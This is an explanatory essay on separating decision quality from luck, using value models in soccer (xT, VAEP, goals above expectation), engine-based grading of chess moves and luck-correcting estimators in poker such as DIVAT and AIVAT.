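Van Roy and colleagues divided the pitch into 192 zones and used data from one English Premier League season, and their values settled after six rounds. Values vary much more across a real pitch than across this one. In the model of the 2019–20 Premier League in Soccermatics' *Evaluating actions*, possession is worth 37.7% right in front of goal and 0.6% at the centre circle.

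A completed pass from the attacking half into the penalty area has a value of 0.073 − 0.022 = +0.051. This is a realised value, since it assumes the pass arrived. If such passes succeed 40% of the time, attempting one has an expected value added of 0.4 × 0.073 − 0.022 = +0.007, and below a success rate of about 30% the attempt is a mistake. Expected threat in its usual form scores only successful moves, so a player who completes two of 20 such passes gets +0.10, even though the 20 attempts together lower the team's expected goals by 0.29.

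The numbers also make shooting from the penalty area look better than it is. A shot there scores 15% of the time and having the ball there is worth only 7.3%, which implies that players should always shoot. But the 15% comes from shots that players chose to take, usually when they could see a way to goal. A player with two defenders in the way would score less often, and a model that uses only the ball's location can't distinguish the two situations. *Contextual xT using Spatial Event Data* (Everett, 2023) proposes adding the positions of attackers and defenders for this reason.

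### Adding the chance of conceding

Expected threat also leaves out what the opponent might do after winning the ball. Van Roy and colleagues found that players pass back into their own penalty area about 19 times a match. These passes can open up space or lead to a goal for the opponent, yet expected threat values nearly all of them at about zero.

VAEP, short for Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities, includes both sides of the risk. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2018), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, define the value of an action as

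[P(score) after − P(score) before] − [P(concede) after − P(concede) before],

where both probabilities cover the next ten actions, whoever has the ball. The state consists of the last three actions, the score and the time elapsed. A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities from past games, which is hard because only 1.5% of states lead to a goal for the team with the ball within ten actions, and 0.5% to a goal against it.

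Decroos and colleagues illustrate the formula with Barcelona's last goal in a 3–0 win at Real Madrid in December 2017. Lionel Messi dribbled into the penalty area, where his team had an 8% chance of scoring. He passed backwards to Aleix Vidal, away from the crowd in front of goal, and the chance rose to 17%. The chance of conceding hardly changed, so the pass was worth 0.17 − 0.08 = +0.09. A measure that rewards only moving the ball towards the goal would have given the pass a low score.

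Vidal then scored, so his shot added 1 − 0.17 = +0.83. A miss would have added −0.17. If this particular shot also had a 17% chance of going in, shooting had an expected value added of 0.17 × 0.83 − 0.83 × 0.17 = 0, and the whole +0.83 came from finishing skill or luck.

VAEP is therefore a realised measure too, but analysts can bring it closer to a grade for the decision by leaving the action's result out of the model's inputs. *Valuing Players Over Time* (2022) compares the two versions and describes the one that includes the result as measuring execution and the one that omits it as measuring intent.

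Nobody can check these grades directly, because no record exists of what a pass was worth. Decroos and colleagues instead checked the underlying probabilities against later goals, then looked at whether the player ratings seemed sensible. In the 2017–18 Premier League, Kevin De Bruyne ranked 72nd in goals per 90 minutes but third in VAEP, while Gabriel Jesus ranked fifth in goals and 204th in VAEP. The ten highest-rated players had a combined market value of €1.11 billion, against €947 million for the top ten in goals and assists. This supports the ratings only weakly, because market values partly reflect reputation, which VAEP is meant to improve on.

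### When the team is not average

Each of these models values a state by what average teams go on to do from there, so its grades can be badly wrong for a team that plays differently.

Suppose a midfielder has the ball in a state worth 0.03. A short pass would keep the value at 0.03. A long ball into the corner would leave an average team with a 2% chance of scoring, but this team has a very fast winger and scores from there 6% of the time. If both passes are sure to arrive, the model grades the short pass at 0 and the long ball at −0.01, although the long ball doubles the team's chance of a goal. A coach who followed these grades would tell the midfielder to stop playing the better pass.

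The missing value goes to the winger, whose later actions raise the state from 0.02 to an average of 0.06 and earn +0.04. The attack's total of +0.03 is correct, because the changes add up to the final result, but the midfielder gets a negative grade for the choice that produced it. A simple pass to De Bruyne can be undervalued in the same way, because the ball is worth more at his feet than an average player's record from that spot would suggest. *un-xPass*, by Robberechts, Van Roy and Davis, describes him as seeing options that other players don't.

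Fitting the model to one team's games would reduce the mismatch, but it would leave far less data and remove the common baseline needed to rank players across teams. Cervone and colleagues, who compare each basketball player with a league-average one, warn that this average player is "completely hypothetical" and that comparing two players in similar roles may be more useful. Decroos and colleagues also acknowledge that it is easier to perform valuable actions at a top club with strong teammates, so even a common baseline doesn't isolate the player's own contribution.

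A value model can also unintentionally learn to identify teams. Broermann, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *H-VAEP and H-xT*, adapted VAEP to handball and tested how well a program could identify a team from its recent actions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61 with one action, 0.66 with three and 0.70 with six. A model that can identify a strong team will predict more success for it and give its players less credit for the same pass, so the model that predicts goals best may not evaluate players best. Broermann and colleagues chose three actions, although six predicted goals better.

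### The run that made the pass

Models built on event data credit the player on the ball, even when a teammate created much of the value. Suppose a striker's run draws a defender away, and a midfielder passes through the gap for a gain of 0.05. Without the run, the midfielder's best pass would have gained 0.01. VAEP and expected threat credit the midfielder with the full 0.05 and the striker with nothing.

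Giving the striker the extra 0.04 isn't obviously right either, because the run would have been worth nothing without the pass. One compromise, the Shapley value from game theory, averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could have joined the move. The midfielder adds 0.01 if counted first and 0.05 if counted second, which averages to 0.03, and the striker gets the other 0.02. But this calculation requires knowing what would have happened without the run, which no data set records.

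Tracking data at least record the run. Researchers have used them to measure how players control space and create it for teammates, according to *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026). *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2025) goes further and models each player as a separate decision-maker. In this model, only the player with the ball can pass, dribble or shoot, teammates choose where to move, and the whole team shares the reward.

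This gives every player's choice a value, including the striker's run. The model predicted players' actions better than an earlier model that used only positions and speeds, and its value estimates were more consistent from one moment to the next. Neither result shows that it divides credit correctly among the players. When everyone receives the same reward, the model has to estimate whose action earned it from situations in which players made different choices.

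### Who takes the shots

Analysts often judge finishing skill by *goals above expectation* (GAX), a player's goals minus the total xG of their shots. The idea is that xG describes an average player, so any surplus must be skill or luck. Davis and Robberechts (2024), in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability*, found three problems with this method.

Luck is the largest obstacle to measuring how well a player finishes. In Europe's five biggest leagues, only 9% of players who shoot at all in a season take more than 50 shots. In Davis and Robberechts's simulations, a player who finishes 25% better than average and takes 100 shots a season scores only 2.4 more goals than expected on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Such a player, about as good as Messi, has a 70% chance of scoring more than expected in at least four seasons out of five. The chance is 42% for a player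 who is 10% better than average and takes 125 shots a season, compared with 19% if each season were a coin flip.

The total also mixes very different shots. Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from 242 open-play shots worth 20.85 xG, which makes him look like a poor finisher, but he scored more than expected from long range. Riyad Mahrez scored 14.6 more goals than expected over five seasons, but only 9.0 more without the 17 shots that deflected off another player.

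The remaining problem is selection. Players who take many shots convert more of their chances than players who take few, at every distance that Davis and Robberechts examined. Because an xG model averages over shots, not players, these good finishers raise the average and look less exceptional than they are. When Davis and Robberechts added 4,000 simulated shots by strong finishers to the roughly 43,000 in their training data, Messi's GAX fell from 127.6 to 120.8, although his goal count had not changed.

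To correct for this, they borrowed a method from research on fairness in AI. It adjusts the model until its predictions are accurate within each of nine groups of players, defined by position and by how often they shoot. An analyst can then choose which average to compare a player with. Messi scored 375 goals from the 1,862 open-play shots in their data:

| Compared with | Expected goals | Goals above expectation |
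|---|---|---|
| The standard model | 247.4 | 127.6 |
| An average player, with each group weighted by its number of players | 225.0 | 150.0 |
| An average attacker who shoots often | 274.3 | 100.7 |

Each of these figures measures something different, so none is the true one. A club that wants to replace a regular striker should care most about the last row. The correction affects the size of a player's surplus more than how players rank. Among 63 Premier League players with at least five goals in 2015–16, it hardly changed the ranking.

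### Repairing goals above expectation

Bajons and Kook propose a different repair. Let Y be 1 if a shot scores and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be 1 if the player under review took it and 0 if someone else did. Ordinary GAX is the sum of (Y − xG) × X over all shots. Their *residualised* version, rGAX, is the sum of

(Y − xG) × (X − f),

where f is the estimated chance that this player would be the one taking a shot like this. Other players' shots now count too, with a small negative weight, so the measure compares the player with others who took similar shots.

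Suppose 100 shots come from the same spot. Our player takes 20 and scores four, and the others take 80 and score eight. An xG model fitted to all 100 gives each shot 0.12, so the player's GAX is 4 − 20 × 0.12 = 1.6. A model fitted to weaker shooters might say 0.08, which raises the GAX to 2.4. For rGAX, f is 0.2, and the sum is

0.8 × (4 − 20 × xG) − 0.2 × (8 − 80 × xG) = 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6.

The xG terms cancel, so the result is 1.6 with either model, and an error in xG does little harm as long as the estimate of who takes the shots is good. However, the repair doesn't restore the goals that the player loses by being part of the average. The other players scored 10% of their shots, and at that rate they would have scored two goals from the player's 20, which makes the surplus 2.0, or 0.4 more than the measure gives. The loss is small for a player who takes few of the shots of a given kind,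 and larger for one who takes many, such as Messi.

Bajons and Kook tested this on the 45,197 shots and 4,308 goals of the 2015–16 season in the five big leagues, plus 2,499 shots from Messi's Barcelona career. They calculated both measures with three xG models, one of which was fitted only to players with at most 30 shots. With that model, GAX rose for every player, while rGAX changed much less.

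The new measure also comes with confidence intervals. For the 2015–16 season alone, Bajons and Kook rated 728 players, and the intervals of the top ten all lay above zero. Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo were in the top 60, but their surpluses were not statistically significant. The intervals don't correct for testing so many players, so the top ten are weaker evidence than they seem. If all 728 were equally good finishers, about 36 would show a statistically significant surplus in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Bajons and Kook acknowledge that no formula can fix the shortage of shots.

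### Few tests on real decisions

Even a perfectly calibrated model might not help a team choose better. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (Zhou and Guan, 2026) reviewed 58 basketball reports on subjects from passing and shooting to contracts. None tracked a team's results after it adopted a decision rule and compared them with a credible alternative. The review covers only published work and isn't a complete census, so teams may have run such tests privately.

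Zhou and Guan give several reasons why a test might not confirm a high modelled value. Players rarely try some actions, so the model has few examples of them. A pass may be valuable only because of who receives it. Opponents adapt once a team starts to repeat a play, and coaches choose plays using information that is missing from the data. As a first step, Zhou and Guan suggest recording a model's recommendations before the results are known, without requiring anyone to follow them. This would test the forecasts, but it couldn't show what would have happened if teams had chosen the rejected options.

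To find that out, a team would have to follow the recommendations in some matches and not in others, and the trial would be very slow because goals are rare in soccer. If the advice raised a team's average from 1.4 goals a match to 1.5, a researcher would need about 2,300 matches with it and 2,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. A single club playing 38 league matches a season would need about 120 years to play that many.

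## Grading chess moves with a stronger player

Chess moves are easier to grade than soccer decisions for two reasons. First, the player knows exactly which position a move leads to, so the luck term for that step is zero. Second, chess has *engines*, programs that play far better than any human. An evaluator can use their scores to estimate the decision loss for every move of every recorded game.

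### Centipawn loss

An engine looks ahead a set number of moves, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming both sides always choose their best move, as *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) explains. The score is in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 is an advantage of about one pawn. *Centipawn loss* is the score after the engine's best move minus the score after the move played. Players can't gain value on this scale because, as the chess site Lichess points out in explaining its accuracy metric, a good move only preserves the position's existing value.

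The same centipawn loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Lichess therefore converts centipawns into winning chances with a curve based on games between players rated 2300. (On the Elo scale that chess uses, most amateurs are between 1000 and 2000 and the world's best are around 2800.) The formula simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

Suppose a player makes a move that loses 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight. The last column gives the move's accuracy score, out of 100, under the site's second formula.

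| Position | Winning chances before | After | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (0) | 50.0% | 24.9% | 25.1 points | 31 |
| Won (+900) | 96.5% | 90.1% | 6.4 points | 75 |

The mistake is about four times as harmful in the even position. A player who is nine pawns ahead may give back a knight on purpose to reach a simpler win, and average centipawn loss would count that as a serious error.

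### Ranking the world champions

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used the chess engine Crafty to compare the 14 world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty searched 12 half-moves deep (six by each side) in more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss per move. Kramnik had the best single match, losing an average of 0.0903 pawns per move against Garry Kasparov in 2000.

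Capablanca liked simple positions, in which everyone makes fewer mistakes. Guid and Bratko therefore measured the complexity of each position and estimated how the champions would have done if they had all faced the same mix of simple and complex positions. Kramnik ranked first after this adjustment.

Crafty had a rating of about 2620, lower than many of the champions it graded. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measures how closely a player resembles Crafty. Crafty's own moves would get a perfect score, and engines that could easily beat it would do worse. One of Riis's examples is a bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001. The move was crushing, and possibly the only one that won, but Crafty counted it as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among the 20 best moves.

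In a letter published alongside Riis's article, Guid and Bratko defended the use of a weaker engine with a small calculation. Suppose three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, and the engine finds it in 70%. Whoever goes wrong picks at random among ten inferior moves. The engine then credits a player whose true rate is *p* with a rate of

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)/10,

which gives 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The figures are too low, but the players are in the right order.

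This works only if the engine's mistakes are unrelated to the players' mistakes, and Riis's examples suggest they are related. An engine with a limited search misses deep moves, which are the moves that distinguish great players. Suppose the engine gets 30% of positions wrong, and these are the deep ones. A deep player finds the best move 90% of the time in all positions. A shallow player finds it 95% of the time in ordinary positions but only 45% of the time in deep ones, which is 80% overall. Under the engine's grading, the deep player scores about 63% and the shallow one about 68%, so the weaker player ranks higher.

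The best way to settle the dispute was to try stronger engines, and Guid and Bratko tried three in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz kept the same order with every engine at every search depth. With Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines of its time, the full ranking changed little, but Bobby Fischer did considerably better and Kasparov overtook Anatoly Karpov. Crafty could separate champions who were far apart, but not those who were close. Guid and Bratko still consider the adjustment for difficulty an open problem.

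### Inferring skill from all the available moves

Finding the best move is little evidence of skill if every other move is terrible. Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) therefore used the engine's values for all the reasonable moves in a position, whereas Guid and Bratko had used only the values of the best move and the one played.

They began by shrinking the differences in lopsided positions, because players at every level make larger errors when one side is well ahead. An advantage of *x* pawns counts as ln(1 + *x*), so falling from +1 to 0 costs 0.69 while falling from +5 to +4 costs 0.18. Each move then gets a weight

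y = exp(−(δ/s)^c),

where δ is how far the move falls short of the best one on this adjusted scale. The player's *sensitivity*, s, reflects how small a difference the player can detect (lower is better), and *consistency*, c, reflects how reliably the player avoids bad moves. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with weight y has probability p₀^(1/y), and p₀ takes the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

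For example, in a position with only two legal moves, the model predicts that players rated 2700 (fitted values s = 0.080, c = 0.513) choose the better move 75% of the time if the gap is 0.2, and 93% if it is 1. For players rated 1600, the figures are 68% and 82%.

Regan and Haworth fitted the model to tournament games in which both players had nearly the same rating. These are some of their results for 2006 to 2009:

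| Rating | Chose the engine's first move | Average loss per move (adjusted scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

An evaluator can therefore estimate a player's rating from the quality of the player's moves, without using game results. With only the first column of percentages, the evaluator would need about 500 moves to tell a 2700 player from a 2400 player with reasonable confidence. The method also allows comparisons across decades. Regan and Haworth found little or no rating inflation, because players rated 2600 in the late 1970s had almost the same sensitivity as players rated 2600 thirty years later.

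At the search depth used for these grades, Rybka 3 played at a rating of about 2650 to 2700. The slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* recommend an evaluator rated 200 to 400 points above the players, so the grades in the bottom rows of the table are more trustworthy than those in the top row.

The international chess federation, FIDE, uses Regan's system to look for cheats, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026). The model predicts how often a player of a given rating should match the engine's first choice, and a player who matches it far more often comes under suspicion. If the chance of a match is 50% on each of 200 moves, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. The usual threshold is around four standard deviations above the expected number, or 129 matches. It has to be high because some of the thousands of honest players scanned will have unusually good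 results.

### Exact tables and the difficulty of the position

An engine's score is only an estimate, but programmers have computed the exact result for positions with few pieces. They worked backwards from positions where the game is over to build *endgame tablebases*, which list whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tables for up to six pieces to grade 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 by elite tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They measured a position's difficulty by its *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.75.

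They then tried to predict blunders by amateurs in a sample where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. With a fuller set of difficulty measures, accuracy reached 75%, and adding ratings and time did not improve it. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

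Skill still matters because small differences add up over a game. An 1800 player almost always beats a 1200 player. When Anderson and colleagues compared only decisions made in the same position, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Yet in several common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers found no strategic reason why. Having more time on the clock reduced blunders mostly when players had about ten seconds or less left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, probably because they were unsure what to do.

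These results matter for grading because players face different positions. Anderson and colleagues found that amateurs behave roughly as if they were 15 times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. For a blunder potential of β, this implies a blunder rate of β/(15 − 14β), which is about 3% at 0.3 and 38% at 0.9. So an amateur who blunders in 5% of the easier positions is doing worse than usual, and one who blunders in 20% of the harder positions is doing much better than usual, despite having a higher raw blunder rate.

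### The best move for a human

Even an exact table of move values assumes that both sides play perfectly afterwards. Suppose a player can choose between a sharp move and a quiet one. The sharp move wins if the player finds three difficult follow-up moves, and loses if they miss any of them. The quiet move leads to a draw with best play, so a tablebase would class it as a blunder, but opponents at this level go wrong and lose 30% of the time.

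If the player finds each difficult move 80% of the time, the sharp move scores 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 points per game. With a draw worth half a point, the quiet move scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so it is better. The sharp move is better only for a player who finds each difficult move at least 87% of the time. The error comes from the baseline policy, as it did for the soccer team with the fast winger. Riis similarly pointed out that in a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, but the best practical choice depends on which mistakes the real opponent is likely to make.

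*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) tested whether positions that an engine rates as equal are equal for people. Park took 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero. Together, these positions had occurred 16.1 million times in one month of online games. For each position, Park compared White's results with what the players' ratings predicted. The typical gap was about two percentage points, favouring White in some positions and Black in others.

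Park split the accounts into two separate groups, and a one-point gap in the first group predicted a 0.69-point gap in the second, even among positions from the same opening. The pattern also held eight months later, so the gaps were not just noise. The side that did worse than expected took longer over its moves, which suggests that it had the harder position to play. But people choose their openings, so some of the gap may come from players who know a particular line unusually well.

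Two points is a small error, and only 71 of the positions had a gap of at least five points in the same direction in both groups. For most opening positions, the engine's evaluation is close enough. It may be less reliable later in the game, when a player has to convert an advantage. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared people rated about 1500 with an engine set to play at that level. From equally good positions, the people scored about 0.08 points less per game.

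### Models of human play

To grade a human's move properly, an evaluator needs to know how people of that strength would continue. The Maia models, trained on human games, predict the move that a player of a given rating will make. The latest version, Maia-3, correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in online blitz games (*Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), compared with 55.9% for an earlier rival called Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position, so no model can get close to 100%.

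Maia-3 also predicts the result of the game from the position and the players' ratings. An evaluator could estimate decision loss for players with those ratings by comparing the predictions after each possible move, although Monroe and colleagues didn't test the model for grading decisions.

The share of moves predicted correctly is a poor test for this purpose, because the evaluator also needs accurate probabilities for the player's mistakes. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the measure for ignoring the natural variability of human choices. In the sharp-move example, the player's most likely choice is the right one at all three steps, so a model that gave only the most likely move would predict a certain win, when the real chance is 51%.

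A model that imitates weak players may still encode information those players miss. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and plays the best move at a high one. The study could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in the model's internal states with about 96% accuracy at every setting. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. A coach could therefore use such a model to estimate how often novices make mistakes, but not to find out what they overlooked.

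### Move 37

When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul in March 2016, the people evaluating its moves were weaker players than the program. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators initially took it for a mistake, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that AlphaGo's network put the chance of such a move at about one in ten thousand.

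Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commentator gives the usual move a 52% chance of winning and move 37 a 45% chance, but that move 37's true chance is 56%. The commentator records a decision loss of seven percentage points for a move that was four points better than the usual one. The error is in the commentator's value model, which comes from centuries of human play. It is not outcome bias, because the commentator grades the move before anyone knows the result.

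A strong player's strange moves can also be mistakes. Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo made an error at move 79. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* quoted DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as writing during the game that the program "thought it was doing well", so AlphaGo's value model was wrong too. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made another odd early move, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether it was a mistake or a creative new idea.

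### What a weaker evaluator can check

A weaker player can still prove that a move is bad by refuting it, for example by finding a forced checkmate for the opponent. The commentators' only evidence against move 37 was that they couldn't see its point, which is much weaker evidence than a refutation.

The evaluator can also wait, because many positions become easier to judge as the game goes on. Crafty missed Kasparov's bishop move at its search depth, but it could probably have scored the position as winning a few moves later and corrected the grade. The evaluator then has to check that the opponent defended well, since a bad move can also lead to a winning position if the opponent blunders.

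We can judge a player by results over many games without judging any single move. AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one, which is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a player exactly as good as Lee would win at least four games out of five 19% of the time. For a score of 40 games to 10 or better, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. Such a record would show that the player chooses well overall, but not which moves won the games.

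If the stronger player also gives its chance of winning after each move, a weaker evaluator can check those forecasts against the results. The player should win about 70% of the time from positions where it forecasts a 70% chance. But forecasts that are right on average can still be badly wrong in a particular position, as AlphaGo's forecast was at move 79.

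## Removing luck from poker results

A poker player can be ahead after 40,000 hands without being any better than the opponent, because the cards affect each result far more than a small difference in skill does. Researchers therefore use a value model to estimate how much of a player's winnings came from the cards, then subtract that amount. If they do this properly, the long-run average stays correct even when the model is inaccurate.

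In Texas hold'em, the game most of this research uses, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. The players bet after each deal. A player who folds gives up any claim to the pot, and the best hand among the remaining players wins it.

### Why win rates take so many hands

Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, matched two simple programs against each other at limit poker, where the rules fix the size of each bet. One always called and the other always raised. Since neither ever folded, every hand was an even gamble for seven small bets (the smaller of the two bet sizes). Yet after 100,000 hands, one program was 2,600 small bets ahead. In a second match, the leader won 0.25 small bets per hand over a stretch of 10,000 hands, which anyone watching would have taken for a huge difference in skill.

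The uncertainty in a player's average winnings shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so halving it takes four times as many hands. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) gives the example of a low-stakes limit game in which the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about $6. In that game, measuring a player's win rate to within five cents per hand takes more than 50,000 hands.

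The spread is wider in no-limit poker, where players can bet all their chips at any time. Researchers measure win rates there in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes, and 100 mbb/h is an immense win rate. In 2015, four professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 90 mbb/h over 80,000 hands, played in seven days. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) notes that even this result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's simulated games, the result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If hands against Claudico varied as much, the standard error of the win rate after 80,000 hands was roughly 13/√80,000 ≈ 0.046 big blinds, or 46 mbb/h, so a lead of 90 mbb/h is only about two standard errors.

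Organisers can cancel some of the luck by dealing the same cards twice with the seats swapped. A person who played both deals would remember the cards, so the Claudico match used pairs of professionals in separate rooms, each playing one side of the deal. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls the improvement modest. Once the two players in a pair act differently, their hands are no longer comparable, and luck affects the results again.

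### Subtracting the luck of each card

A more effective method is to estimate the luck of every card. Let V be a value model that estimates a player's final winnings from a given state. When the dealer turns a card, its luck is the value of what happened minus the probability-weighted average value of what could have happened:

luck = V(after this card) − Σ p(c) × V(after card c),

where the sum runs over every card *c* that could have come and p(c) is its probability. This is the luck term from the split between decision and luck, applied to the dealer's moves. The evaluator adds up the luck of all the cards in a hand and subtracts the total from the player's winnings.

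Suppose two players have each put their last $50 into the pot, with one card to come. Of the 44 unseen cards, 11 win the hand for the first player and 33 lose it. The first player's average result is 0.25 × $50 − 0.75 × $50 = −$25.

An accurate value model gives +50 after a winning card and −50 after a losing one, with a weighted average of −25. If a winning card comes, the luck is 50 − (−25) = 75, and the corrected result is 50 − 75 = −25. If a losing card comes, the luck is −50 − (−25) = −25, and the corrected result is −50 + 25 = −25, so a single hand gives the exact expected value whichever card comes.

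A vague model might give only +10 after a winning card and −10 after a losing one, for an average of −5. The luck is then +15 or −5, and the corrected result is +35 or −45. A backwards model gives −50 after a winning card and +50 after a losing one.

| Value model | Result if the player wins | Result if the player loses | Long-run average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +50 | −50 | −25 | 43 |
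| Accurate | −25 | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| Vague | +35 | −45 | −25 | 35 |
| Backwards | +125 | −75 | −25 | 87 |

All three models leave the average at −$25. The vague one removes some of the spread, and the backwards one doubles it.

### Why the average stays correct

The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any moment when the dealer is about to turn a card. Card *c* comes with probability p(c), and the value model gives V(c) for the state that follows.
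2. Let A be the weighted average, Σ p(c) × V(c). It is the same number whichever card comes, and the luck of card *c* is V(c) − A.
3. Averaged over all the cards, the luck is Σ p(c) × V(c) − A = A − A = 0.
4. This holds at every deal, however the players got there. The total luck in a hand therefore also averages zero, and subtracting it leaves the average winnings unchanged.

The steps don't require an accurate V or knowledge of how the players choose their actions, but step 3 does require the true probabilities. If the evaluator believed that half the cards won, the accurate values would average 0, and both corrected results would be 0 instead of −25.

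Step 2 requires the same value model whichever card comes. Suppose an evaluator sees the card first and then picks whichever of the three models gives the player the highest score. That is the backwards model after a winning card (+125) and the accurate model after a losing card (−25). The average becomes 0.25 × 125 − 0.75 × 25 = +12.50, so a player who loses $25 on average appears to win $12.50.

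Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proved the general result. They also proved that a perfectly accurate value model gives the smallest spread of any method that always keeps the average correct, and that a nearly accurate one comes close. Improving the value model therefore reduces the spread of the estimated win rate and has no other effect on it. For example, if the estimated luck has a correlation of 0.9 with the winnings and the evaluator scales it optimally, the variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of what it was, so only about a fifth as many hands are needed for the same precision.

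### A correct average from wrong grades

Grades for single decisions don't have this protection. Suppose a player must pay $20 to call or fold, and the pot already holds $60. One card is still to come, and a fifth of the possible cards would win the hand for the player. Counting a fold as zero, the call is worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 = −$4. But the value model wrongly counts another tenth of the cards as winners, so it estimates the call's value at 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20 = +$4. A player who makes this call gets a grade of +4 every time, and playing more hands won't correct the error.

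The same flawed model still gives the right win rate. When a real winner or an obvious loser comes, the corrected result is +4. When one of the falsely valued cards comes, the player loses $20 and the evaluator also subtracts $56 of supposed good luck, for a corrected result of −76. The average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 76 = −4. The error in the grade for the call reappears with the opposite sign later in the hand, and the two cancel. (Potential-based shaping, a method for training AI agents, relies on a similar cancellation.)

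Billings and Kan work through a hand in which the grade depends on the value model. Alfred holds an ace and a king, pairs the king, and is ahead until the last card gives Betty a straight. He loses 11 small bets, but they grade his decisions as better than Betty's, by 1.46 small bets with a simple value model and by 1.19 with a more careful one. Both grades are far more sensible than −11, but one hand isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

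An earlier tool of theirs compared each action with what the player would have done after seeing everyone's cards. It counted Alfred's bet on the last card as a mistake, although he had good reason to think the king was winning. It also favoured cautious players, who fold doubtful hands early and so have fewer decisions judged against cards they couldn't see. Even under a fairer standard, some states have no single best action, because a player who always bets good hands and never bluffs becomes predictable.

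### From DIVAT to AIVAT

Billings and Kan replaced that tool with DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (the D is for Darse Billings). Its baseline policy is a set of expert-made rules for how much two players would normally bet with their hands. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that the more careful version of DIVAT is a case of their general method, the *advantage sum*.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT on 10,000 hands of limit poker between an expert and a program that the expert knew how to beat. DIVAT cut the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets per hand, so an evaluator needed about a seventh as many hands. With raw winnings, it took around 800 hands to show that the expert was better, compared with around 100 with DIVAT. They also tried DIVAT on a match between a program and a copy of itself, and the estimate quickly settled near the correct answer of zero.

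DIVAT's rules covered only two-player limit poker. White and Bowling's MIVAT, the Informed Value Assessment Tool, instead learns its value model from past hands, using facts such as pot size and the strength of each player's cards. They fitted it to 450,000 hands and tested it on 50,000 others. In two-player limit poker, it was nearly as good as DIVAT and didn't need an expert to write rules. They also applied it to games that had no such tool, where it reduced the standard deviation by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

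MIVAT corrects only for the cards, but good poker players also randomize their actions. A program might bluff with a certain weak hand 30% of the time and check the other 70%, so whether it bluffs in a particular hand is also luck. AIVAT, the action-informed version by Burch and colleagues, corrects for this when the evaluator knows the program's probabilities. If the value model gives +10 for the bluff and 0 for the check, the average is +3. The evaluator subtracts 7 after a bluff and adds 3 after a check, and these corrections average zero, as they do for cards.

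AIVAT also averages the result of a hand over all the private cards the program might have held, giving more weight to cards that would have made its actual bets more likely. It can do this because opponents can't see those cards, so they would have acted the same way if the program had held others and made the same bets.

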